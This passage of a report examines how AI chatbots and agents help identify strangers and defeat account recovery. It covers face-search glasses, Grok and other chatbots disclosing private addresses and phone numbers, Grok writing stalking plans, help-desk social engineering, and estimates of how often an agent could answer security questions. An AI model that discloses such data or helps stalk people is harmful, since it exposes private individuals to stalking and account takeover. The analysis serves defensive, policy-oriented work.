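A face-search engine turns each face in its collection of web images into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures of the same person. Given a new photo, it returns the pages with the closest matches. A better language model won't help the engine find someone who has no picture in the collection.

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes, a face-search site. PimEyes found web pages showing the face the camera had captured, and a language model worked out the person's name from those pages. A people-search site then supplied the home address, phone number and relatives. In *I-XRAY*, Nguyen and Ardayfio credit the language model with making the process fully automatic. The face search made it possible to identify a stranger, and the language model sped up the reading, which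 a person could have done.

404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reports that the students tested the glasses on some people without their knowledge. They didn't release the code or give a success rate. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab says they also tested the system around the Harvard campus, where students probably have more photos online labelled with their names than most people do.

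I-XRAY couldn't identify the 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox because he had opted out of PimEyes, according to LISNews's *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*. This is the clearest evidence that the index limits whom the system can identify. It is only one case, but it fits how the system works. Opting out protects a person only from the sites that honour the request, and some people told the students that they couldn't get themselves removed from the people-search site.

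Company rules are the other main limit. Developers of the major chatbots restrict their use for identifying people by face, and 404 Media described the students' glasses as something big technology companies had refused to release.

### Smart glasses since 2024

Meta's manufacturing partner sold more than 7 million pairs of the company's smart glasses in 2025, according to *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026). In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that the glasses' companion app contained an inactive feature, NameTag, that would have alerted wearers when it recognised someone. According to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026), the app was on more than 50 million phones, and Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report. Meta called the feature purely exploratory.

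Meta had also licensed face recognition software from a Pentagon supplier for up to 10 million face templates, according to WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*. With one template per person, that would cover about 3 percent of Americans. None of these systems was ever active for users, so the students' demonstration went further than anything Meta has sold.

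Regulators are moving from warnings about smart glasses to bans, investigations and privacy controls, according to Kimery (2026) in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*. Dent (2026) reports in *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* that US senators asked Meta at the end of October how it limits the privacy risks of its glasses.

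People disagree about whether smart glasses need their own rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, wants governments to punish misuse under existing laws and strengthen privacy through a general federal law. Collins argues that American law still focuses on recording and consent and overlooks identification. Collins has the stronger point about enforcement, because people can't complain about a search they never noticed. But Ambrose is right to be wary of rules for a single device, since face-search sites also accept photos from ordinary phones. A rule about who may search a site's index of faces would cover photos from both glasses and phones.

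### When a photo answers a security question

Recognising a face adds little to an attack on account recovery, because the attacker usually starts with a name or an email address. It matters more when the target is a stranger, such as someone on a train. The attacker can use the face to find the person's name, and the name to find a list of relatives. The surname of an uncle on the mother's side is often the mother's maiden name, which can be the answer to a security question.

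Locating a photo can directly help an attacker when the answer to a security question is a place, such as a birthplace, a first school or the street where someone grew up. The attacker also has to know what the place meant to the person. A model might find the exact address of a small brick house in a picture, but without a caption such as "my childhood home", the house could be anyone's. A photo of Sarah Palin outside Wasilla High School, captioned as the place where she met her husband, would have given Kernell the answer he spent the most time on.

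The security question also determines how precise the location has to be. On the worldwide street views, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates were precise enough to answer a question about the city 67 percent of the time and one about the street 5 percent of the time. Some answers can be read from a photo without locating it, such as a school's name on a sweatshirt or a dog's name on its tag.

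## Observed cases: deployed chatbots and real attackers

Most cases outside the laboratory involve ordinary chatbots that gave someone's personal details to a user who simply asked. There is much less evidence about people who set out to harm a particular target. In one well-known series of account takeovers, the attackers relied on phone calls to company help desks, and AI may not have helped them.

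### Home addresses from Grok

In December 2025, reporters at the news site Futurism tested Grok, xAI's chatbot. They gave its free web version the names of 33 people who weren't public figures and asked for an address, often adding nothing else. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok gave a correct current home address for ten of them, a former address for seven, and a correct workplace for four. In about a dozen cases the details belonged to someone else, and Grok often listed several people with similar names and asked for more information to narrow the search. It refused outright only once.

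Grok also gave the reporters information they hadn't asked for, including phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests, citing privacy. xAI's terms of service forbid using Grok to violate a person's privacy. The company didn't respond to Futurism's request for comment.

Ten out of 33 is 30 percent, but a sample this small would fit a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 47 percent, even if the reporters had picked the names at random. Futurism doesn't explain how it picked them. The test may also have been harder than a real search, because a stalker usually knows the target's town or rough age and could use it to choose from a list of people with the same name. At least one of Grok's lists included the right person's current address.

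Dupré acknowledges that the addresses were already in people-search databases. These sites are crowded and hard to read, and Grok seemed good at checking them against social media, workplace pages and school records. But nobody timed a person doing the same search, so we can't tell from the test how much Grok helped. Someone with a subscription to a people-search site might have found the same ten addresses nearly as fast, though Grok clearly removed the price and most of the effort.

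Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an essay for the privacy group EPIC, cited the test in urging chatbot companies not to fuel doxxing that starts with data brokers, the firms that compile and sell personal records. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor run by the organisation of mostly rich countries, classes the disclosures as harm that has already happened, not just a risk. It counts the disclosure itself as the harm, and it is based on news stories rather than a second test. Futurism didn't report that anyone had turned up at one of the addresses.

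Days before the test, X users had asked Grok for the home address of the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, and Grok appeared to give the right one.

### Phone numbers, right and wrong

In May 2026 the journalist Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. The Slovenian magazine Monitor later published a translation, *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*. In one of Guo's cases, a doctoral student at the University of Washington got Gemini to reveal a colleague's private number. According to a notice from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, a team there is studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information.

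In another case, Gemini gave a man's phone number to someone who wasn't looking for him. A software developer in Israel received a WhatsApp message in March from a stranger who wanted help with an account at Paybox, a payment app. The stranger sent a screenshot in which Gemini gave the developer's number as Paybox's customer support line. The developer had never worked for Paybox, and the company confirmed that it doesn't offer support on WhatsApp. When he asked Gemini the same thing, it gave him a third person's number. Guo tried too and got the number of a separate credit card company.

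The developer found that someone had posted his phone number on a local question-and-answer site in 2015. The number had been public for over a decade but hard to find in practice, until Gemini gave it to strangers who had a reason to call.

Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, a November 2026 report by a small outlet, describes a similar case in Spain. An engineer got at least eight misdirected calls or messages in three months after Gemini and ChatGPT gave his number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. Guo also mentions a Reddit user who complained of a month of calls from people seeking a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, but she couldn't verify the story.

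In these cases the number was real but the description of its owner was wrong. Such an answer is of little use to an attacker researching a known person, but it is still a privacy problem for the owner, who can't correct it and usually learns of it only when somebody calls.

It's hard to tell how common any of this is. DeleteMe, which charges to remove people's details from websites, told Guo that customer queries about generative AI had risen by 400 percent in seven months, to a few thousand. ChatGPT accounted for 55 percent of them, Gemini for about a fifth and Claude for 15 percent. Those shares probably reflect how many people use each product more than how often it leaks. DeleteMe benefits from public worry about leaks, and MIT Technology Review is one of its business customers, as Guo disclosed.

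In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), the journalist Matt Novak reports that he tested five chatbots on himself. ChatGPT gave a phone number and a home address that had both been his until a few years earlier, and warned that the number might be out of date. When he asked for another number in California, it gave one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give his number, and Grok still refused when he claimed that it was a matter of life and death. Gemini did name him as the owner of a number he typed in, which the other chatbots wouldn't do, but he gives that number out freely.

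Novak's results are almost the reverse of Futurism's five months earlier, when Grok answered and ChatGPT declined. Novak asked about one journalist's phone number, while Futurism asked for the addresses of private people, so the two tests don't show whether either product changed, though xAI may have tightened its rules in between. The differing results are a good reason not to rank companies on a handful of prompts.

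Experts told Guo that the models had most likely picked up phone numbers in training. ChatGPT, however, seems to have found Novak's number by searching for it, in a PDF of a public-records request that he had sent to a US agency in 2016. If so, taking the file down would have helped him.

Phone numbers weren't always private. Novak points out that American cities used to deliver a book of nearly everyone's numbers and addresses to every home. But the phone book covered only one area and didn't list subscribers' relatives or previous homes.

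### A family on Facebook

The Grok and ChatGPT users had to think of their own questions, but in September 2026 Meta's assistant supplied the question as well. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) describes a woman in Utah who had posted a video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in a car. The girl's face was visible, but her mother hadn't said her name, and said she had never published either daughter's name on the account.

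Under the Facebook copy of the video, Meta AI suggested asking who the child was. The mother clicked the suggestion, and the answer named both daughters. It seems to have drawn on years of posts, mostly by relatives such as the grandparents. Meta AI then suggested asking about the girls' ages and worked them out from birthday posts and birth announcements, including one the grandmother had shared.

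This is the same kind of aggregation that the profiling experiments measured, but the user had not planned to profile anyone. It also shows how little control people have over their own obscurity. The mother had been careful for years, but her relatives had published the names.

Her screenshots don't show how much a stranger would have seen. She was presumably using her own account, which may have had access to relatives' posts that the public couldn't read. If Meta AI drew only on posts she could already open, it saved her the time of finding them, and a stranger would have learned less. Even then, it could be dangerous if used by an estranged relative or former partner who remains connected to part of the family.

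### Details that could answer a security question

Some of these disclosures matter more for account recovery than for stalking. A former address is of little use to a stalker, but it may be the answer to an out-of-wallet question. With former addresses included, 17 of the home addresses in Futurism's test might help someone pass an identity check, compared with ten that would be useful to a stalker. The lists of relatives may matter even more, because they can help identify a maiden name.

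In the most direct example, from *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) used ChatGPT's deep research mode to look into an individual, and it found the name of the person's cat in a comment in a web page's underlying code. An ordinary visitor wouldn't see the comment, and although anybody can open a page's code, few people would search it for a pet's name.

A pet's name from a reliable page would be a much better guess than a popular pet name. But this is a single redacted example, and a cat's name helps an attacker get into an account only if the owner chose that security question, answered it truthfully and meant that cat.

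This report relies on anecdotes like this partly because privacy researchers have mostly studied other things. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92 percent dealt with memorised training data or with protecting users' chats from exposure. Less than 8 percent dealt with other topics, including models that infer personal details or collect them from the web.

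### Stalkers and abusive partners

In another test of Grok, reporters at Futurism asked how a stalker might pursue a former partner and got a detailed plan in several phases. Grok also wrote a plan for following a classmate and suggested places to wait for celebrities. The test shows that Grok would help a stalker, but it doesn't document a real case because the requests came from journalists.

The headline of an October 2026 article, *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers* (Mehrotra, 2026), suggested a broader problem. The article appears to refer to *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026). That study mainly examined whether ChatGPT, Claude, and Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots built for victims of domestic abuse, give good advice to people whose partners spy on them or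 harass them through technology.

The researchers took 193 questions from earlier studies, Reddit and Quora. They classed 54 as hostile because the person asking sounded as if they might be the abuser, for example by requesting spyware that works on a recent iPhone. All four chatbots sometimes helped with hostile questions, and Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of them. That share may rest on few questions, because the researchers rated only 49 of each specialist chatbot's answers by hand, and six of those were to hostile questions.

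"Manipulative prompts" is also a strange description of the method, because the researchers didn't set out to trick the models. They did give GPT-4o and Claude every question with an introduction that presented the user as a victim of abuse who wanted to stay safe, which may have made some of the hostile questions look legitimate. The two models dated from August 2024 and February 2025, and the study didn't test whether a chatbot could research a named person. It provides decent evidence that safeguards missed some questions about spying, but almost none about search-enabled agents.

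The study's main results concern victims who asked chatbots for help. Prakash and colleagues list recovery questions among 28 means of abuse in the literature, but the chatbots rarely warned victims that a partner might guess the answers, and 15 times they left out the advice to choose answers that aren't obvious. They failed 27 times to tell people to have search results removed or to set up alerts for their own name. One chatbot suggested a VPN to someone whose former partner kept trying to get into their accounts, but a VPN hides a user's internet address and doesn't protect a password.

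An abusive partner needs little help from AI to answer the victim's security questions, because they learned many of the answers while living together. A search-enabled agent becomes more useful after the victim has left, because the former partner doesn't know the victim's new address or employer.

### Help desks

Since at least 2023, a loose criminal group called Scattered Spider has taken over employees' accounts at large companies, often by phoning the IT help desk. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023) describes callers who pose as employees and persuade staff to reset a password or move the second login step to a new phone. The FBI wrote the advisory with agencies in the US, Canada, Australia and the UK, and they updated it in July 2025 with findings from investigations through June. By then the group had turned to retailers and insurers, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents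 Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025).

In these targeted attacks on account recovery, the attacker deals with a person instead of a web form. The callers first learn what the help desk asks for, then collect those details about a particular employee, and then request the reset. The FBI and its partners trace the personal information to social media, other open sources, commercial intelligence tools and leaked databases. An AI agent could do some of that research, but they don't mention AI in their account of the calls. The callers can also ring the company again and ask somebody else for information that no search engine covers.

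The clearest record of such calls comes from a lawsuit that Clorox, the American maker of bleach, filed in July 2025 against its IT contractor Cognizant over an intrusion in August 2023. Clorox says it had told Cognizant's help desk to send callers to a self-service reset tool. If the tool wasn't available, staff were to ask for the caller's manager's name and the caller's user name in the company's identity system. After a reset, staff were to email both the employee and the manager.

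According to Clorox, the staff asked for none of this. In one transcript the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect", and the Cognizant employee offers to provide one. SecurityWeek reports that, over several calls, staff also reset the extra login checks from Okta and Microsoft. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that Clorox puts the damage at $380 million, about $50 million of it for repairs and the rest from lost business.

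Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and that it wasn't responsible for Clorox's cybersecurity. The lawsuit contains only three partial transcripts, chosen by Clorox, which is seeking damages. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist not involved in the case, said in Insurance Journal's report that a fair judgment would need the full transcripts.

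If Clorox's account is right, AI could not have helped the callers, because nobody asked them any questions to verify their identity. The attackers are also unlikely to have used an AI agent for research, because the intrusion came more than a year before the first of the profiling experiments.

The check that Clorox says it required would have been better than none, but the manager's name was a weak part of it. Many employees' managers are easy to identify from professional networking sites or a company's own pages, so a caller could often find the name with a search engine, and an AI agent could find it faster. The user name was probably harder to find online. The confirmation emails might have been the most useful part because they didn't depend on what the caller knew, although they would have gone out after the reset.

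### Tracing an answer back to a model

There is no evidence that an AI agent answered security questions in any of the takeovers described here, but such an attack would leave few signs of AI involvement. A recovery page log or help-desk recording shows that someone gave the right maiden name, but not whether they found it with a chatbot, found it on a genealogy site or heard it in conversation.

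Victims are also poorly placed to tell whether an attacker used a chatbot. They may learn that someone reset their password, but the attacker did the research earlier and on other people's websites. The people in the phone number cases found out about the chatbots only because strangers contacted them by mistake. In the Israeli case, the person found out from a screenshot the stranger sent, which an attacker would have no reason to send.

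AI developers may hold logs of a user asking about the victim, but they usually can't see what the user did with the answer, and they choose which cases to publish. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no log. To connect an account takeover with a model, investigators would probably need to seize the attacker's devices or get a confession. Kernell's method is known in detail largely because he posted an account of it.

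## Account recovery: which checks fall to research and what replaces them

Apparently no published study has had an AI agent answer the security questions of consenting people and then checked the answers with them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, list such guessing among the attacks they think feasible but didn't try, because they saw no easy way to make a test both realistic and ethical. Their view seems too pessimistic, since Schechter and colleagues ran such a test in 2009, in which volunteers' acquaintances guessed the answers. An agent could take the acquaintances' place.

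The nearest related result concerns passwords. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) reports that language models given 20,000 invented personal profiles, with details such as names, birth dates and hobbies, guessed under 1.5 percent of the passwords in ten tries. This tells us little about security questions, because a truthful answer to one is a fact that may be on a web page, while people make passwords up. Until somebody runs the experiment with security questions, we can only estimate by multiplying rough guesses.

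### An estimate for one fictional person

Nora Pell is a fictional school secretary, aged 46, whose email provider asks for her mother's maiden name. A stranger who sends an agent to look for it succeeds only if four things are true:

- Nora gave the real name when she opened the account (t).
- The name is online, or follows from facts that are (o).
- The agent finds it and attaches it to the right Nora Pell (a).
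- The wording matches what she typed (w).

The chance of a correct answer is P = t × o × a × w, where each factor is the probability that one step succeeds, given that the steps before it have succeeded.

All the values below are invented, but some are loosely based on data. On the higher reading of Google's data, 37 percent of people gave false answers, so 0.63 is a reasonable low value for t and 0.8 a middle one. The value for o draws on Texan public records, which left only one possible maiden name for 30 percent of the people in the birth records, and on the fact that more family history has gone online since 2005. With t = 0.8, o = 0.4, a = 0.7 and w = 0.95, the chance is 21 percent.

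The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the other three at their middle values.

| Step | Low value | P | High value | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answer | 0.63 | 17% | 0.95 | 25% |
| Fact is online | 0.1 | 5% | 0.7 | 37% |
| Found, right person | 0.4 | 12% | 0.95 | 29% |
| Wording matches | 0.7 | 16% | 1 | 22% |

P is 2 percent with all four at their low values and 63 percent with all four at their high values. That range is too wide to be useful as a forecast, but it shows where a measurement would help most. The biggest unknown is how often the fact is online at all, which the profiling experiments didn't measure.

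The result also depends on the question. The last column of this table gives the chance that a perfect agent would succeed, meaning one that finds any fact that is online and never confuses two people.

| Question | t | o | a | w | P | Perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 34% | 43% |
| Mother's maiden name | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 21% | 30% |
| First school | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 13% | 19% |
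| First pet | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 4% | 8% |

Better models mostly raise a, so even a perfect one would get Nora's mother's maiden name less than a third of the time. A better model can also infer facts that no page states, which in effect raises o, but that doesn't help if the account holder gave a false answer. For some questions, such as favourite food, guessing a common answer like pizza will usually work better than research, because few people's favourite food is on a web page.

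### Two questions about the same family

Suppose Nora's provider also asks for her father's middle name, and the same four numbers apply as for the maiden name. If the two answers were independent, an agent would get both right about 4.5 percent of the time (0.21 × 0.21).

For a researcher, the formula is P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given the first). If the agent got the maiden name right, then Nora answers such forms truthfully, somebody has put her family's records online, and the agent has found the right Nora Pell. A family tree that lists her mother very probably lists her father too. Only the wording could still be wrong, so the chance of getting the second answer right is about 95 percent, and the chance of getting both right is 20 percent. If Nora might lie on one question and tell the truth on the other, the chance of both falls to about 16 percent.

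So the second question cuts the agent's success rate from 21 percent to between 16 and 20 percent, although the provider may be hoping for 4.5 percent.

Asking for the name of a first pet as well as the maiden name works much better, because family trees don't list pets. With the values above, an agent would get both right about 1 percent of the time, though Nora's sister would probably know both.

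### Stranger, colleague and cousin

An acquaintance may know the answer without any search. If k is the chance of that, and the attacker looks the name up whenever they don't know it, the formula becomes

P = t × w × [k + (1 − k) × o × a]

Suppose a is 0.5 for a person searching by hand for 18 minutes and 0.7 for the agent. Suppose also that k, the chance of having already heard the name, is 0 for a stranger, 0.1 for a colleague and 0.9 for a cousin.

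| Attacker | Searching by hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 15% | 21% |
| Colleague | 21% | 27% |
| Cousin | 70% | 71% |

An agent raises the chance of success by about six percentage points for the stranger and the colleague and by about one for the cousin. On these numbers, a stranger with an agent has the same chance as a colleague who searches by hand. The only measured rate close to this is the 17 percent for untrusted acquaintances in 2009, which covered many different questions and involved no search.

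Six points is a modest gain, and it depends on the gap between 0.5 and 0.7, which I made up. If the baseline were someone who gives up after one page of results (a = 0.2), the stranger's uplift would be 15 points.

### A thousand targets

Carlini and colleagues focus more on the economics of attacks than on whether a model beats a person on one target. For an attacker who wants money, they calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the attack. Until now, attackers have had to choose between spending a lot of effort on one valuable target, such as a bank, and running one crude attack on millions of people. Ordinary people were fairly safe from tailored attacks because the labour cost more than the attack would earn. Language models can do that labour, so Carlini and colleagues expect attacks that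 are both tailored and widespread.

The model's mistakes matter less to such an attacker than to most AI users. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses about a tenth of the proceeds.

Cost was still an obstacle when Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. Google's older scanning tool cost $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, with a precision just under 70 percent. A language model found over 600 with a precision above 95 percent, but even the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues expect the price to keep falling, and point out that GPT-4o mini was more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

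Researching strangers adds a cost for each target, which an attacker can avoid by running the same attack on everyone. The table applies the numbers for Nora to a thousand people like her, using the earlier costs based on Chen and colleagues of about $6 per person for a student's time and $3 for an agent's run.

| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $6,080 | $3,000 |
| Correct answers | 152 | 213 |
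| Cost per correct answer | $40 | $14 |
| Cost per account, if one correct answer in ten gets the attacker in | $400 | $141 |

Suppose a stolen mailbox is worth $60 to the attacker. If a correct answer were enough to open it, the attack would make money whether a person or an agent did the research, although few criminals would spend weeks reading to find the answers. If a further check stops nine in ten correct answers, both methods lose money. In this example, the further check affects profit more than the choice between a person and an agent.

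That protection depends on the agent's price, however. With the further check in place, an attacker breaks even if the agent costs about $1.28 per target. A $3 run builds a whole profile, and looking up a single fact should cost much less. The calculation also doesn't apply to a stalker or a former partner, who has only one target and isn't after a profit.

### What else stands in the way

Many services don't ask security questions when a user needs to recover an account. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 239 popular online services in 2017 and 2019, most of which checked an email address or a mobile phone instead. The service sends a link or a code there, and knowing where the user went to school doesn't help an attacker read it.

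The weakness of emailed reset links is that the email account then protects all the others. If the mailbox itself has a security question, as the one Kernell targeted in 2008 did, someone who answers it can request reset links from the other services.

Some services also calculate a risk score for each recovery request, as Büttner and colleagues describe. The service compares data such as the requester's internet address and browser type with the account's history. If the risk is low, the normal procedure goes ahead. If it is medium, the service adds a step, such as a puzzle to block automated programs or a question about the account. If it is high, the service may refuse the request.

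They tested this on their own accounts. Between October 2021 and March 2022, Google asked for an old password when the recovery attempt came from a browser the account had never used, though the user could skip this step. If a phone was signed in to the account, Google normally asked the user to tap a button on it. If the internet address was also new, the user also had to select on the phone the two-digit number shown on the recovery page.

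The difference between familiar and unfamiliar browsers was larger for an account that used a phone number as a second login step. On a familiar browser, a user with access to text messages but not to the account's email could register a new address and get a reset link there after 48 hours. During that time Google sent the owner notices so they could stop the process. On an unfamiliar browser, the same user couldn't recover the account. A correct maiden name wouldn't have helped an attacker in either case.

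The other services did less. LinkedIn added a puzzle when the request came through Tor, a browser that hides the user's location, and Amazon did so for one older account out of six. Dropbox and the games shop GOG treated both kinds of request alike. Büttner and colleagues picked all five companies because they were known to assess risk at login, so the average website probably does worse. They cite another study in which more than three quarters of 208 services didn't assess risk at login. Their own tests ended in early 2023, and the companies may have changed their procedures since, as Google sometimes did from one day to the next during the tests.

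Limiting the number of attempts does little to stop someone who has already found the right surname through research, because they need only one attempt, or a few if they are unsure of the wording.

### Checks that an attacker can talk past

A random, recent code is safe from research, even if some people know it, because no web page can contain it. Research can still help an attacker persuade someone who has the code or can waive it.

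| Check | What research can supply | Whom an attacker might persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Security question | The answer, if it is online | Staff who accept a near miss |
| Emailed link or code | The address, but not the code | The owner |
| Texted code | The phone number, but not the code | The owner, or the phone company |
| Familiar device | Nothing useful | Support staff |
| Code saved on paper | Nothing useful | The owner |
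| Code sent to a friend | Who the friend probably is | The friend |
| New identity check | Name, birth date and address, but not the document or the face | Staff who handle exceptions |

*SoK* (2024), a review of research on web authentication, warns that attackers can often trick people into sharing a code, even when the company has told them never to share it. A caller who knows your bank, street and last employer can impersonate the bank more convincingly. An attacker who persuades a phone company to move your number to a new SIM card receives the texted codes directly. The help-desk callers described earlier also relied on persuasion, and by Clorox's account they needed hardly any facts.

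So agents threaten these other checks indirectly, by making a false story easier to prepare. I also haven't seen any measurement of how much that raises the success rate of a phone call.

### What breaches had already ruined

Criminals were answering out-of-wallet questions in bulk long before AI agents existed. In May 2015 the US tax agency, the IRS, disclosed that criminals had obtained other people's tax records through its Get Transcript service. They had the victims' Social Security numbers and birth dates from other sources, and they also correctly answered questions that only the taxpayer should have been able to answer. The IRS first estimated that there were about 100,000 victims and later raised its estimate to more than 700,000 accounts.

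Two years later intruders stole data on about 147 million Americans from Equifax, one of the credit reporting companies whose files are used to create such questions. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, then looked at how six agencies checked the identities of people who applied for benefits and services online. GAO's *Data Protection* (2019) warned that thieves could use data from breaches like this one to answer the questions, but its summary doesn't count any frauds that followed from the Equifax data.

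By then NIST had issued guidance, in 2017, that effectively prohibited agencies from using such questions for sensitive applications. The agencies had got to very different stages:

| Agency | Position in 2019 | Basis on which GAO closed its recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| IRS (Get Transcript) | Had stopped | None needed |
| General Services Administration (Login.gov) | Had stopped | None needed |
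| Veterans Affairs | Still used questions for some people | A plan with milestones |
| Social Security | Meant to reduce or end them, no specific plan | A plan with milestones |
| Postal Service | Meant to reduce or end them, no specific plan | A replacement in use for one service |
| Medicare and Medicaid | No plans to stop | A plan with time frames, October 2023 |

GAO now lists all its recommendations from the audit as implemented, but for three of the agencies it had recommended only a plan. All three produced one, though the Medicare and Medicaid agency took more than four years. GAO's follow-up doesn't establish that any of the three has stopped asking the questions.

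David Temoshok of NIST explained the ban in a 2019 interview with PYMNTS. He said that after so many breaches, the information behind the questions was "pretty much publicly available". He added that organisations were still using the questions.

Questions drawn from credit files already provided little security before AI models could search the web. An agent searching the open web usually won't find the size of someone's car payment, but it could find a former address.

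Breaches also exposed some answers to questions about family, schools and pets, as at Yahoo, but a thief could use only the answers in the file. Everyone else was still protected because they weren't interesting enough to research. Cheap agents remove that protection, which mostly affects people like Nora, whose accounts nobody would have spent an hour on.

### What the American standard now requires

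NIST replaced its 2017 guidelines in July 2025. The new *Digital Identity Guidelines* include a volume on identity proofing, which means establishing who a new applicant is. It states that knowledge-based verification or authentication "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification" (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025). The capitals mark a binding requirement. Knowing a Social Security number doesn't count as evidence of identity either.

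The same volume makes an exception for knowledge-based verification (KBV) in fraud checks. A provider "MAY employ KBV as part of its fraud management program". This makes some sense if the provider treats a wrong answer as a warning but doesn't take a right answer as proof of anything. But genuine customers forget their answers so often that many warnings would be false. Temoshok and colleagues say that providers should give people who fail an automated fraud check access to a "trusted referee", a trained member of staff who can decide unusual cases.

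They also require providers to keep failed applicants from learning which of their details were correct, because a thief could otherwise use the form to find the errors in a stolen file. Providers must also check death records, which helps catch relatives who apply in a dead person's name. These rules make sense in an age of AI agents, although the reasons given for them don't depend on AI.

The companion volume on authentication covers account recovery. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, recognise four methods, and security questions are not among them:

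- **Saved recovery codes.** The provider issues a code when the customer enrols, and the customer keeps it offline, for instance on paper. It must contain at least 64 random bits, which allows about 18 billion billion possibilities, and it works once.
- **Issued recovery codes.** The provider sends a code of at least six digits to an address that it has already verified. The code expires after 10 minutes if it goes by text message or voice call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post within the contiguous United States.
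- **Recovery contacts.** The code goes to a trusted person whom the customer named in advance, and that person passes it on. It may stay valid for an extra 24 hours.
- **Repeated identity proofing.** The customer goes through some of the original identity check again.

One code is enough to recover a basic account. If the account normally needs two factors, such as a password and a phone, the customer needs two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a login factor that still works, or a new identity check. The provider must notify the customer, or someone the customer has chosen, of every recovery.

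The section on recovery doesn't explicitly ban security questions. A provider must support at least one of the four methods and may add its own, "e.g., interaction with a CSP agent", meaning a member of the provider's staff, if it documents the alternative and bases it on a risk analysis. A call centre that asks for a maiden name might try to qualify under this provision, but it would have to explain why it trusts an answer that is not accepted as proof of identity in the other volume.

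A separate rule in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* forbids services from prompting people to use security questions, such as the name of a first pet, when they choose a password.

All of this binds only federal agencies and the systems covered by their rules. Banks, phone companies and shops may choose to follow it.

### Who still asks

Recent evidence on how widely security questions are still used is thin, and I know of no 2025 or 2026 survey of banks or call centres. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), a study of how people regain accounts protected by more than a password, described security questions as still popular for account recovery. A year later, *SoK* called them "widely disgraced". Both may be right, since companies can keep using a method for years after researchers stop trusting it.

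Some services still use personal facts as a quick check when someone opens a link. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) examined the private links that companies send to customers by text message. Among the services that leaked data, 97 percent showed it to anybody who had the link. Some others first asked for a fact such as a date of birth or a surname. In one case the researchers found the surname in other messages to the same phone number, which left only the date of birth, and the service set no limit on guesses. Each fact that an attacker finds leaves less to guess. There are only about 29,000 dates in 80 years, and anyone who knows the person's age can rule out nearly all of them.

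Other researchers are trying to improve the questions with the same technology that weakens them. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a language model reads a document about the user, such as personal information or recent account activity, and writes new questions from it. The user answers in ordinary language, and the model judges whether the meaning is right. This could also help an attacker who doesn't know the exact wording of an answer, as when Kernell had to try several variations before "Wasilla high" worked.

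Accepting looser wording helps impostors as well as customers, so the scheme compensates with more questions. But as the calculation for Nora's parents shows, if all the questions come from one document of personal information, someone who has found most of those facts online can answer most of the questions, and five questions may protect little better than two. Recent account activity is a much better source. A stranger can't search for what Nora bought last Tuesday, and the answer changes every week, so an old breach doesn't help. Her husband might know the answer, though, and anyone who can already read her email would.

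### People whom the replacements leave out

The best argument for security questions is that customers don't need to own anything to use them. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) makes this case for all knowledge-based authentication, including passwords. Such authentication works anywhere, is cheap, needs no device issued in advance, and lets people stay pseudonymous. The catalogue still advises against relying on knowledge alone wherever security matters.

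Officials also told GAO during its audit that not all applicants have a mobile phone that an agency can use to verify them. The health department, which is responsible for Medicare and Medicaid, at first rejected GAO's recommendation because it didn't think the alternatives were feasible for the people it serves, many of whom are old, disabled or poor. GAO replied that various alternatives existed, and the department later agreed to make a plan.

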